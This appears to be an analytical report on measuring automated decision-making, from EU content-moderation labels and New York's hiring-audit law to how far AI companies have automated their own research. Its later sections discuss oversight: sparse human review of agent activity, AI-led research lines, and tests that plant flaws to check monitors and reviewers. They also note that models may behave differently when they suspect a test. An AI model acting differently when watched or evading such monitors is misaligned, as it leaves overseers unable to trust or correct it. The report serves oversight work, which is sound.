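| Facebook | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 99% | 94% of removals were automatic |
| Instagram | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 93% | 98% of removals were automatic |
| Pinterest | Detection by people, partially automated decision | 98% | Broadly consistent |
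| Snapchat | No automation | 74% | No detailed figures |
| LinkedIn | Automated detection, decision by people | 64% | Fairly close |
| YouTube | Automated detection, decision by people | 51% | Broadly consistent |
| X | No automation | 100% | 37% of actions on content and 74% on accounts were automated |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labelled no decisions as fully automated, even though its reports describe software removing posts by itself. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen the label "partially" because its staff check the software's accuracy. They disagree with that choice because nobody is involved when the software removes a particular post. Their reading seems right for a database of individual decisions, since checking a sample afterwards doesn't involve a person in each decision.

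This one label has a large effect. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci examined 630 million records from the same eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok's fully automated records made up about 24% of the total. Meta filed 237 million records and still labelled none of them fully automated. If Meta had labelled them all that way, the fully automated share across the eight platforms would have risen by another 38 percentage points, with no change in how anyone moderated content.

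X's entries are harder to explain by differences in definition. In late 2023, X said that people had detected all the content and made all the decisions, always on the day the content appeared. In late 2025, it still marked nearly all its records that way. But its reports describe machine-learning models that sometimes act without human review.

### What the 2025 template changed

On 1 July 2025 the European Commission changed the database's categories and keywords to match a new common template for the companies' periodic reports. *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, published by the Commission, presents this as a way to compare platforms and to check the database and the reports against each other. The official list of changes doesn't include either automation field, so "partially automated" remained just as open to interpretation.

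Trujillo and colleagues (2026) used the new format to make that comparison. They counted restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should be about the same in both sources. The two counts were fairly close for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million such actions but had filed 150,000 records. Snapchat reported 19.8 million and had filed 690,000. YouTube reported 30 million for users' content and had filed 170,000. X reported 20.9 million and had filed none, because it sends the database only actions against illegal content.

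For advertisements, YouTube's two counts differed by less than 2%, but the shares of actions labelled automated differed by 1.5 on the study's scale, nearly as much as 50% and 100% would. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether such gaps come from mistakes, different counting methods or different readings of the rules. They recommend that the Commission define full, partial and no automation more precisely and check reports automatically before publication.

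The categories have a similar weakness. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) quotes an estimate that more than 99.8% of records cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. It points out that anything those terms specifically prohibit is also a breach of the terms. A company can therefore truthfully choose either the specific category or the catch-all "other violation", and the form has no rule for choosing between them.

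### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The ratio measures bias and would be the same whether a recruiter reviewed every rejection or none.

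New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this phrase to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

The weighting rule depends on how finely an employer splits its criteria. In the table, the employer always gives software 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, and never lets the software overrule anything.

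| Criteria as the employer lists them | Heaviest criterion | Covered by the weighting rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Software score 40%, interview 60% | Interview | No |
| Software score 40%, experience in interview 30%, communication in interview 30% | Software score | Yes |
| Software's skills score 20%, software's personality score 20%, experience 30%, communication 30% | Two interview criteria, tied | No |

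A regulator might reject some of these lists as artificial, but the employer writes the list. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the employer also decides whether it is subject to the law.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law, uses no automated decision tool, or has concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. The share of covered employers that published an audit could therefore be anywhere from 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

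City officials also had trouble enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one breach among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). These are unproven, but they suggest that the city's count was low more because its reviews were weak than because employers complied. The department struggled most when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). It has since agreed to most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,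 NYC Promises Improvements*).

### One set of refusals under different rules

The weaknesses of these laws would all affect an insurer's count of automated decisions. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims in a year. Its AI system refuses 100 by itself. Handlers approve another 500 of the system's recommended refusals without really examining them, and they investigate and refuse the remaining 400.

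| Rule for counting a refusal as automated | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No person took part | 100 | 10% |
| No person took part, but the insurer treats monthly sample checks as taking part | 0 | 0% |
| The system refused alone, or staff almost always follow its recommendation | 600 | 60% |

The 10% and 60% figures differ because the decision is now made in the system's recommendation rather than the handler's approval. A law that covers only the last step misses the 500 refusals, as Article 22 would have done if SCHUFA had won. But it is not obvious how far back to trace a decision. The recommendation might depend on a damage estimate from another company, which might depend on a third company's price list.

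The drop to zero happens because the insurer is allowed to classify itself. It can get that result without lying, and Meta may sincerely regard its decisions as partially automated. Outsiders can correct for a generous definition only if they can see which cases it covers.

A threshold word in a reporting law can exclude cases altogether. If a law required reports only on systems that "substantially" replace judgement, the insurer could conclude that handlers' approvals keep its system below the threshold and report nothing. Regulators would then not see the 500 recommendations or the 400 refusals that handlers investigated, and would have no total from which to calculate rates. Recording every refusal, with a field for the degree of automation, is safer. The Digital Services Act does this for restrictions on content. Analysts who disagree with a label can then reclassify the cases.

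### Checking labels against dates

Researchers have found many errors in the Digital Services Act's records by checking the records themselves, which is a good reason to collect them. X claimed that people made every decision on the day the content appeared. Researchers could see that this was implausible because each record gives the date of the content and the date of the decision. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, credit the database with revealing X's inconsistencies.

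Daily counts are also useful because they show changes that a six-month total would hide. On 5 October 2023 YouTube's records showed 732,400 decisions, compared with a median of 112,800 a day. Almost all were decisions to disable advertisements, recorded as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues found implausible. LinkedIn's records fall sharply at weekends, which fits its statement that people make most of its decisions, although its users are also less active on those days.

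Speed is another way to check platforms' reports of human review. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million records and found that automated moderation was generally faster. In France, where TikTok relied more on manual detection, its median delay was over 30 days. A platform that reported slow, careful human review but acted within minutes would deserve a closer look, but the database records only dates, so it can't be used to compare speeds within a day.

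Outsiders can run these checks only while they can get the records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the daily files can be downloaded for 18 months, after which the Commission archives them and publishes only aggregate statistics. Anyone who wants to recode old decisions under a new definition has to download the files within those 18 months.

The records also don't include the moderated content, so researchers can't judge whether a decision was right. Appeals provide some evidence. According to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million decisions over two years through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions is probably lower. The database has no field for appeal results, so it can't show whether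 platforms reverse automated decisions more often than human ones.

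## One laboratory measured in several units

AI companies report voluntarily on how much of their own research they have automated, and each picks its own units. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures for AI's share of code and tasks, hours of agent work and success rates, and METR published an outside estimate of Anthropic's pace. The figures describe similar work over a few months, yet AI's share ranges from zero to over 90%.

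### A task list for AI research

The O*NET occupation closest to this work is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI objected that almost everything an AI engineer does involves software, and that O*NET has no finer description. A rater would have to give a single score that covers both fixing a crashed program and designing a new way to train models.

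Epoch AI wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks from a literature review and brainstorming. The tasks are grouped into subcategories within six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", starts with something like a finished benchmark and ends with a set of results. Its subcategories are monitoring runs, keeping hardware clusters working, and keeping the models that serve users stable.

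Epoch AI split tasks whose parts AI might take over at different times. It also split work that needs "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, more finely because people disagree about that work. These finer splits can change AI's share of tasks in a simple count. If AI leads four of eight routine tasks and neither of two tasks that need taste, its share is 40%. Splitting each of those two into three lowers its share to 29% (4 of 14). Epoch AI also considered arranging the list by stage of model development, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared under several stages, so a count of entries would have included them several times.

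Epoch AI's six automation levels are "not used" (0), "marginal" (1), "assists" (2), "collaborates" (3), "leads" (4) and "autonomous" (5). When a task moves from "collaborates" to "leads", the AI takes over many of the choices within it, but a person still approves the result.

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. It also warns that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up dramatically, and that the work itself may change. For example, AI systems might never need to write a memo summarising their results if they can pass findings to one another another way. If AI research came to look nothing like human research, a list of tasks based on human work would not cover it.

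### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic applied this scale to its own research in September 2026. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 nodes at several levels, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. In August, over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above and 26% was at "leads", up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was "autonomous".

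Sampling from written records favours work that leaves a written trace, and a decision two managers make over lunch to cancel a project may leave none. The list also comes from July, so if Anthropic used it to rate February's work, the February figure leaves out anything staff had stopped doing by July. A Claude model rated the work of other Claude models, so the ratings are open to the circularity objection that Yin and colleagues raised against exposure scores.

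IT之家 describes the index without giving its weights. The 26% means about 98 categories if every finest-level category counts equally, or about 3,900 tasks if every sampled task does. Those AI-led tasks could fall in far fewer than 98 categories if they are common chores.

The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the cut-off is. Suppose that in February 1% of the work was at level 4 ("leads"), 89% at level 3 and 10% at level 2, and that by August a quarter of the work had moved from level 3 to level 4. The share at level 4 would have risen 26-fold, while the average level would have risen from 2.91 to 3.16. Averaging has the problem of treating the levels as equally far apart, but the February average would have shown readers that most of the work was one level below the cut-off.

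Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the series, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.) The start and end of the series fit very different curves. If the share was exactly 1% in February 2026, a straight line puts it at 51% in February 2027 and an S-shaped logistic curve puts it at 92%. A constant growth rate puts it at 676%, which is impossible. Even if the share at "leads" really reached 100%, people would still approve the output of every task.

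### What "90% of code" shows

The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, put the share at over 80% for May, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. But a 90% figure was already circulating alongside the 80%. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leadership estimated the total share at more than 90% when it included scripts and experimental code. Someone who compared the 80% with that 90% could mistake the difference for growth, when the second figure was only measured over a broader set of code.

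The share doesn't show whether people write less code than before, either. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that means 800 lines instead of 100, and Claude wrote 80% of them, the engineer wrote the other 160, which is more than the 100 merged in 2024. Some staff clearly did stop writing code, and one said they had written none for about five months, but the two company-wide figures don't establish that most people stopped.

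Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa, of METR, argues that a large rise in code needn't mean a similar rise in research. If researchers spend half their time coding and half reading, planning and interpreting results, and every project needs a fixed amount of both, then even instant coding would let them complete only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise would require at least four times as much code per project. For instance, researchers might test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

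Anthropic has some evidence that the extra code was useful. It says it doesn't reward staff for lines written. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Many of its staff also consider Claude's code about as good as human code. The increase is therefore unlikely to be mostly padding, but the share of code Claude writes still doesn't measure the share of research it does.

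A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects more broadly that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how having AI changes what a company does. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude the work would probably have been postponed. Suppose a company's planned projects need 100,000 lines and AI writes 60,000 of them. If AI then adds 300,000 lines of clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done, its share rises from 60% to 90%, although it still does 60% of the planned work. The clean-up may be valuable, but it doesn't replace any work that people would have done.

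Authorship also doesn't show who approved the code. The 90% would be the same whether an engineer read every line or nobody did. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site, which leaves most of them for people to catch.

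The figure is also approaching its maximum of 100%. Raising Claude's share from 90% to 99% increases it by a tenth but cuts the share that people write by nine tenths.

### Agent hours and success rates

OpenAI has used time as a unit. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in September 2026, and 5.7 by November. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an agent workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves in it. An agent that runs around the clock completes three agent workdays every 24 hours, so two agents per researcher would be enough to reach 5.7.

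Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, or 86% of all hours. OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 to one is equivalent to 85%. However, Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If the six hours included such waiting, only about 1.2 of them would be work.

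An hour of an agent's time also produces a different amount of research than an hour of a person's. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap between a weak baseline and a strong one they closed. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours, or 100 agent workdays. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week, or ten human workdays. The agents therefore closed about one percentage point per workday, compared with 2.3 for the researchers. The last part of the gap was probably harder to close than the first, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the agents.

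Averages can also hide heavy users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Their agents could make up much of the total while most of their colleagues run one or two.

The agents look less capable when measured by success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

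The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they delegated 60 checks and 40 of these coding tasks, the agents would succeed on 57% of them. With 40 checks and 60 coding tasks, the rate would be 47%. If a check takes half an hour and a coding task takes four hours, the agents in the first case would complete only 34% of the work measured in hours. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also delegate harder tasks, so the rate could fall even as the agents improve.

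In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and the failure at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in November can both be true, because a system can complete some tasks that take days without being reliable at everything people give it, and researchers may delegate tasks that are not well defined.

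Anthropic reports success rates in yet another unit, the session. In May, Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The gap between 76% and 46% doesn't show which company has the better agents, because the first figure is a share of sessions and the second is a share of delegated tasks of a certain length.

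OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. It counts agent use as an input, and lines of code, experiments and a score for model capabilities as outputs. For anyone interested in the pace of research, code and most experiments are closer to inputs, even though code is what engineers produce.

### METR's estimate of the pace

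For METR's *Independent Assessment*, a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's staff surveys and its internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

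That 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of total progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, which is 40% of current progress. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2.

The estimate is also quite uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much that evidence supports the doubling. Much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. An AI system that made Anthropic twice as good at improving benchmark scores might help much less with problems where nobody agrees on what a good result looks like.

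In May, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the granularity of the questions. For example, a survey that asks only whether AI could replace a researcher would not show whether it could do most of the researcher's work. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its metrics from inside the company.

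### One project, many figures

The table puts the main figures side by side.

| Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 90% of merged code is by Claude | Code | Who chose what to build, and who approved it |
| Anthropic: over 90% of work at "collaborates" or above | Tasks | How much of each task people still direct |
| Anthropic: 26% of work at "leads" | Tasks | Whether the AI-led tasks belong to the same projects |
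| Anthropic: 6 agent hours per employee hour | Running time | What the agents achieved |
| OpenAI: 5.7 agent workdays per human workday | Running time | What the agents achieved |
| OpenAI: 46% success on two-to-four-hour tasks | Delegated tasks | Work that researchers kept for themselves |
| METR: about twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | Progress on well-defined tasks | Work without clear answers |

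A single project could produce nearly all of these numbers. Suppose a researcher spends a week testing a new training method, with six agents running throughout working hours. The project has 20 equally weighted tasks. AI leads five, including monitoring the test run, and collaborates on 14. It only assists with the last, deciding whether to pay for a full-scale run. The agents write 920 of the 1,000 lines of code that the researcher merges.

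AI then accounts for 92% of the code and works six hours for every human hour. It is rated "collaborates" or above on 95% of the tasks, "leads" on 25% and "autonomous" on none. If the same project would have taken two weeks without AI, the pace has doubled. AI has made none of the decisions to spend the company's money on a full-scale run.

Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and safety staff read about 50 of them, which is roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. But these are reviews by dedicated safety staff, and the count leaves out engineers who check what their own agents have done, so people may see more agent activity than these figures suggest. It still can't be assumed that they read all of it, since Wilmers and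 colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

### Research that AI leads from start to finish

A company-wide share doesn't show how the AI-led tasks are spread across projects. Suppose a laboratory has 20 lines of research with 20 equally weighted tasks each, and AI leads 104 of the 400 tasks, or 26%. If these are spread evenly, AI leads about five tasks in each line and people lead the other 15. But AI could instead lead every task in five lines, plus four tasks elsewhere. In those five lines, people would approve outputs but would no longer direct any of the tasks.

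The second arrangement is riskier. People who do some of the work in every line have many chances to notice that an early result looks wrong. When AI leads every task, a mistake in an experiment's design can pass through the code, the run and the analysis, and the person who approves the final result may see only a tidy summary. If the agents were badly trained and favoured a certain answer, that bias could affect every step.

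Grouping tasks by type can remove such a line from the results. Epoch AI's categories, such as monitoring runs, cut across projects. Suppose the laboratory's list has 20 categories, each with one task from each of 20 lines of research. AI leads every task in one line and collaborates on every task in the other 19, so it leads 5% of the tasks. But if a rater gives each category its most common level, all 20 categories are rated "collaborates", and the share at "leads" is zero.

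A real project could be far smaller than one line of research in 20. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The supervision project took 800 agent hours, which is less than two minutes of work for that many agents. Agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran the tests and shared the findings, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Even so, a project of that size on a more sensitive subject would have no visible effect on a company-wide percentage. For that reason, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to flag lines of research in which AI leads every task.

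### From AI-led tasks to high-level decisions

Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research draw a stronger conclusion from the 26%. In their summary, they write that the rise from under 1% means high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model, are "increasingly handed off to AI agents". Later in the report, they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover. They write that people still set the higher-level directions, senior staff still control the consequential go/no-go decisions, and companies "may soon begin" to delegate such decisions.

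The rise in AI-led tasks would support the summary's conclusion only if some of those tasks were high-level decisions and if leading a task included the power to make the final decision. The percentage doesn't show whether any of the tasks were high-level decisions. The second condition conflicts with the scale, because a person still approves the output at level 4. For example, an AI system could lead a safety assessment by running the tests and drafting the conclusions, while a committee still decided whether to accept it.

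Suppose a laboratory's work consists of 100 equally weighted tasks, and three of them are deciding whether to start a large training run, whether to use a new model internally and whether to release it. The share of AI-led tasks could rise from 1% to 97% with people still making all three decisions. It could also stay at 3% while AI took over all three. Only a share above 97% would prove that AI makes at least one of these decisions.

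A footnote in the report makes a more modest claim, that people plausibly no longer have to make granular decisions when AI leads a task. This nearly follows from the definitions, since people make the decisions at level 3 and mostly supervise at level 4. If Anthropic's ratings are right, many small choices about how to do the work passed to Claude between February and August. Some of these choices, such as which test results to leave out of a summary, could matter a great deal.

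Other evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing a direction. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off on a detour and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall. The test also measures only capability, so it doesn't show that anyone let Claude choose the direction.

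OpenAI's September account agrees with the later part of the Apollo report. People at OpenAI set research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. This is the company's own description of formal authority, and it doesn't show how much these people rely on output from AI systems.

The best argument for Pistillo and colleagues' worry is in another part of their report. AI agents already generate data and environments for testing other models, and they summarise, filter and analyse the results. A committee that decides whether to release a model may therefore get many of its premises from AI, much as the insurer's handler gets the cost estimate and the fraud flag. The committee could lose some of its real authority while keeping its formal authority, whether AI led 26% of the company's tasks or 1%.

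## Choosing units that let overseers track delegation

A regulator who wanted to know how much real authority a release committee still had could not find out from the share of tasks that AI leads or the share of code it writes. An overseer needs a unit that meets six conditions:

- It gives the same result when someone divides the same work differently.
- It appears in records that companies keep or could easily start keeping.
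- It gives more weight to releasing a model than to correcting a typo.
- It changes when real authority changes, even if formal authority doesn't.
- Two companies that work in the same way get the same figure.
- A company can't improve its figure without changing how it works.

The table rates eight units against these conditions. The ratings are judgements, and another overseer might rate some units one step higher or lower.

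| Unit | Survives regrouping | In records | Reflects stakes | Tracks real authority | Comparable | Hard to improve on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Agent hours | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Tasks by automation level | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Turns | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Actions | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
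| Permissions | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Decisions | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Overrides | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |

Lines of code and agent hours are easy to collect and don't depend on a task list. But line counts treat test code the same as code in the system that shuts agents down, and a company can raise its agent hours by including time that agents spend waiting. The number of turns depends on how people phrase their requests, so a programmer who combines three requests into one hands over the same work in a third of the turns. Override rates can overstate how much control people exercise, since an approver who changes only punctuation in every proposal has an override rate of 100%.

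Permissions capture stakes well because a company can list high-stakes actions, such as "release a model", by name, but they record only formal authority. Tasks rated by automation level do moderately well on almost every criterion. They would do better if each task were weighted by hours and someone outside the company wrote the task list.

Decisions are the only unit not rated poor on any condition, though they are rated just fair on four of the six. Some decisions leave no record, companies choose which ones to list, and the person who signs off on a decision may have contributed nothing to it. Most recent proposals for overseeing AI research try to fix one of these weaknesses.

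### Listing the decisions that people keep

Pistillo and colleagues want each AI company to disclose which major go/no-go decisions it reserves for people. Their candidates include approving a costly training run, scaling up an experiment, deploying a model internally or externally, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and retiring a model. They suggest that CAISI, a US government standards centre for AI, draw up a common list so that companies report on the same decisions.

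A list of tasks can't fully replace a list of decisions. Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks includes deciding which experiment to run next and what to add to the main model, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Companies haven't filled this gap yet. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions", without naming any.

Chan and colleagues propose a related record, a list of the permissions agents have for actions such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, with any important exceptions noted. They rate its feasibility as moderate to high, because a company that uses agents must already decide what those agents can access. The list can also give an early warning, because a company usually changes a permission before its agents use it, while most measures of automation describe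 what has already happened.

The hard part is choosing how specific each permission should be. "May change production code" covers both a label on a web page and the software that stops a runaway agent. An entry for one named file would be clear, but no other company would have the same file. A workable compromise is a short list of broad actions that all companies share, with each company adding its own details under each action. Chan and colleagues also point out that a very reliable system may need less oversight for the same permission, so a longer list of permissions isn't always worse.

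Counting exceptions would make the list measure practice as well as policy. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every experiment above a certain size. Its agents start 200 such experiments in a quarter, and staff waive the approval for 30 of them. Under the policy, agents start none of these experiments without approval, but in practice they start 15% of them that way.

### Recording AI's part in each decision

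To find out who shaped a decision, Chan and colleagues would survey the people who made it. The survey covers high-stakes choices such as launching a training run, dividing computing power among teams and deploying a model. Respondents tick every statement that applies:

- AI generated the initial options.
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
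- AI made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes.
- AI raised a risk that changed the decision.

They then rate how crucial the AI was overall and describe how anyone oversaw it.

The company should report the share of decisions for which people ticked each statement, rather than add up the ticks, because a higher total doesn't necessarily mean the AI had more authority. A decision gets three ticks if AI supplied analysis, drafted the memo and raised a risk, even though people may have made a choice the AI argued against. If AI only made a recommendation that everyone adopted, the decision gets one tick, though the AI probably had more authority over it.

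Collecting the answers takes little extra work if the company adds the questions to forms that people already sign before a training run. Chan and colleagues still rate the survey's feasibility as only low to moderate, because it requires defining the decisions and agreeing on what counts as AI involvement. They also warn that the answers are subjective and researchers may understate the AI's part to protect their reputations. People may also understate it unintentionally, since over half of the analysts in the farming cooperative trial felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. Document histories can partly check the answers by showing who wrote the first draft and whether it already contained the recommendation.

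Companies will object that the answers reveal their strategy, and Chan and colleagues agree that this information is highly sensitive. They suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly published as totals for the whole industry. Publishing only totals protects secrets but can hide a company that delegates far more than the others. Suppose five companies each make 40 high-stakes decisions a quarter, and one lets AI approve half of its decisions while the others let it approve none. The industry total is 20 out of 200, or 10%, which is also what it would be if every company had handed over a few of its less important ones. The regulator therefore needs each company's figures, even if the public sees only the total.

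### Testing whether approvers use their own judgement

A signature shows who approved a proposal but not whether that person would have noticed a mistake in it. Pistillo and colleagues would test this by planting deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents among the real ones and reporting the share of planted proposals that people override.

US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the evaluator knows, alongside patient samples, or face sanctions.

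Airport and laboratory tests have clear right answers, but a proposal for a training run can be wrong in ways that experts would argue about for weeks. A flaw is therefore usable only if everyone would recognise it once somebody pointed it out, such as a missing safety evaluation or a cost estimate that is ten times too low. The test can show whether approvers read the file, but not whether an AI system is steering them between two defensible options. Detecting that would require the influence test.

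As with the insurer's handlers, the catch rate needs a second figure beside it, in this case the share of sound proposals that approvers reject. An approver who rejects 75% of the flawed proposals and 75% of the sound ones shows no sign of telling them apart.

A company could raise its score by planting easier flaws. Outside evaluators should therefore write the flaws and keep their difficulty steady from quarter to quarter. Someone outside the approval chain also needs the power to withdraw a planted proposal before anyone acts on it.

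Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. The problem is worse for rare decisions. If approvers see 40 real proposals and 12 planted ones in a quarter, almost one proposal in four is a test, and they will soon expect tests. The company could plant fewer, but it would then wait longer for a useful result. It is safer to treat the catch rate as an upper bound. Expecting tests may also do some good if it makes approvers read every proposal more carefully.

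Pistillo and colleagues propose a broader version of the test for everyday work. Testers would plant flaws, such as a compromised code change, across all agent activity and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the people behind them. Suppose they plant 200 flaws. The monitors flag 160, and reviewers correctly confirm 152 of those. Engineers notice another four among the 40 that the monitors missed, so 44 of the 200 flaws, or 22%, get through. The company could use separate figures for each stage to decide what to fix, since people confirmed 95% of the flaws they were shown but found only 10% of those the monitors missed. AI companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, none has run or published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

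### Review time, defects and delays

Planted flaws are artificial, so an overseer also needs evidence from real work. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens. It would separate time spent on research, such as designing experiments and writing code, from time spent prompting AI, debugging it and reviewing its output. Companies would report the mean and median time for each activity. A shift from research to reviewing would be strong evidence of automation, and the review hours would show how much oversight people do.

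Overseers need to compare the hours spent on review with the amount of work reviewed. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week reviewing 1,000 AI outputs, or three minutes on each. A year later it spends 60 hours a week on 3,000 outputs. Total review time has risen by 20%, but the time per output has fallen by 60%, to 72 seconds.

Staff may object to software that monitors their screens, and Chan and colleagues list privacy as one of the main obstacles. The software also can't record someone thinking about a result on the way home, or distinguish a hard hour of reviewing from an easy one. Reporting only team totals would ease the privacy problem and still give overseers most of what they need.

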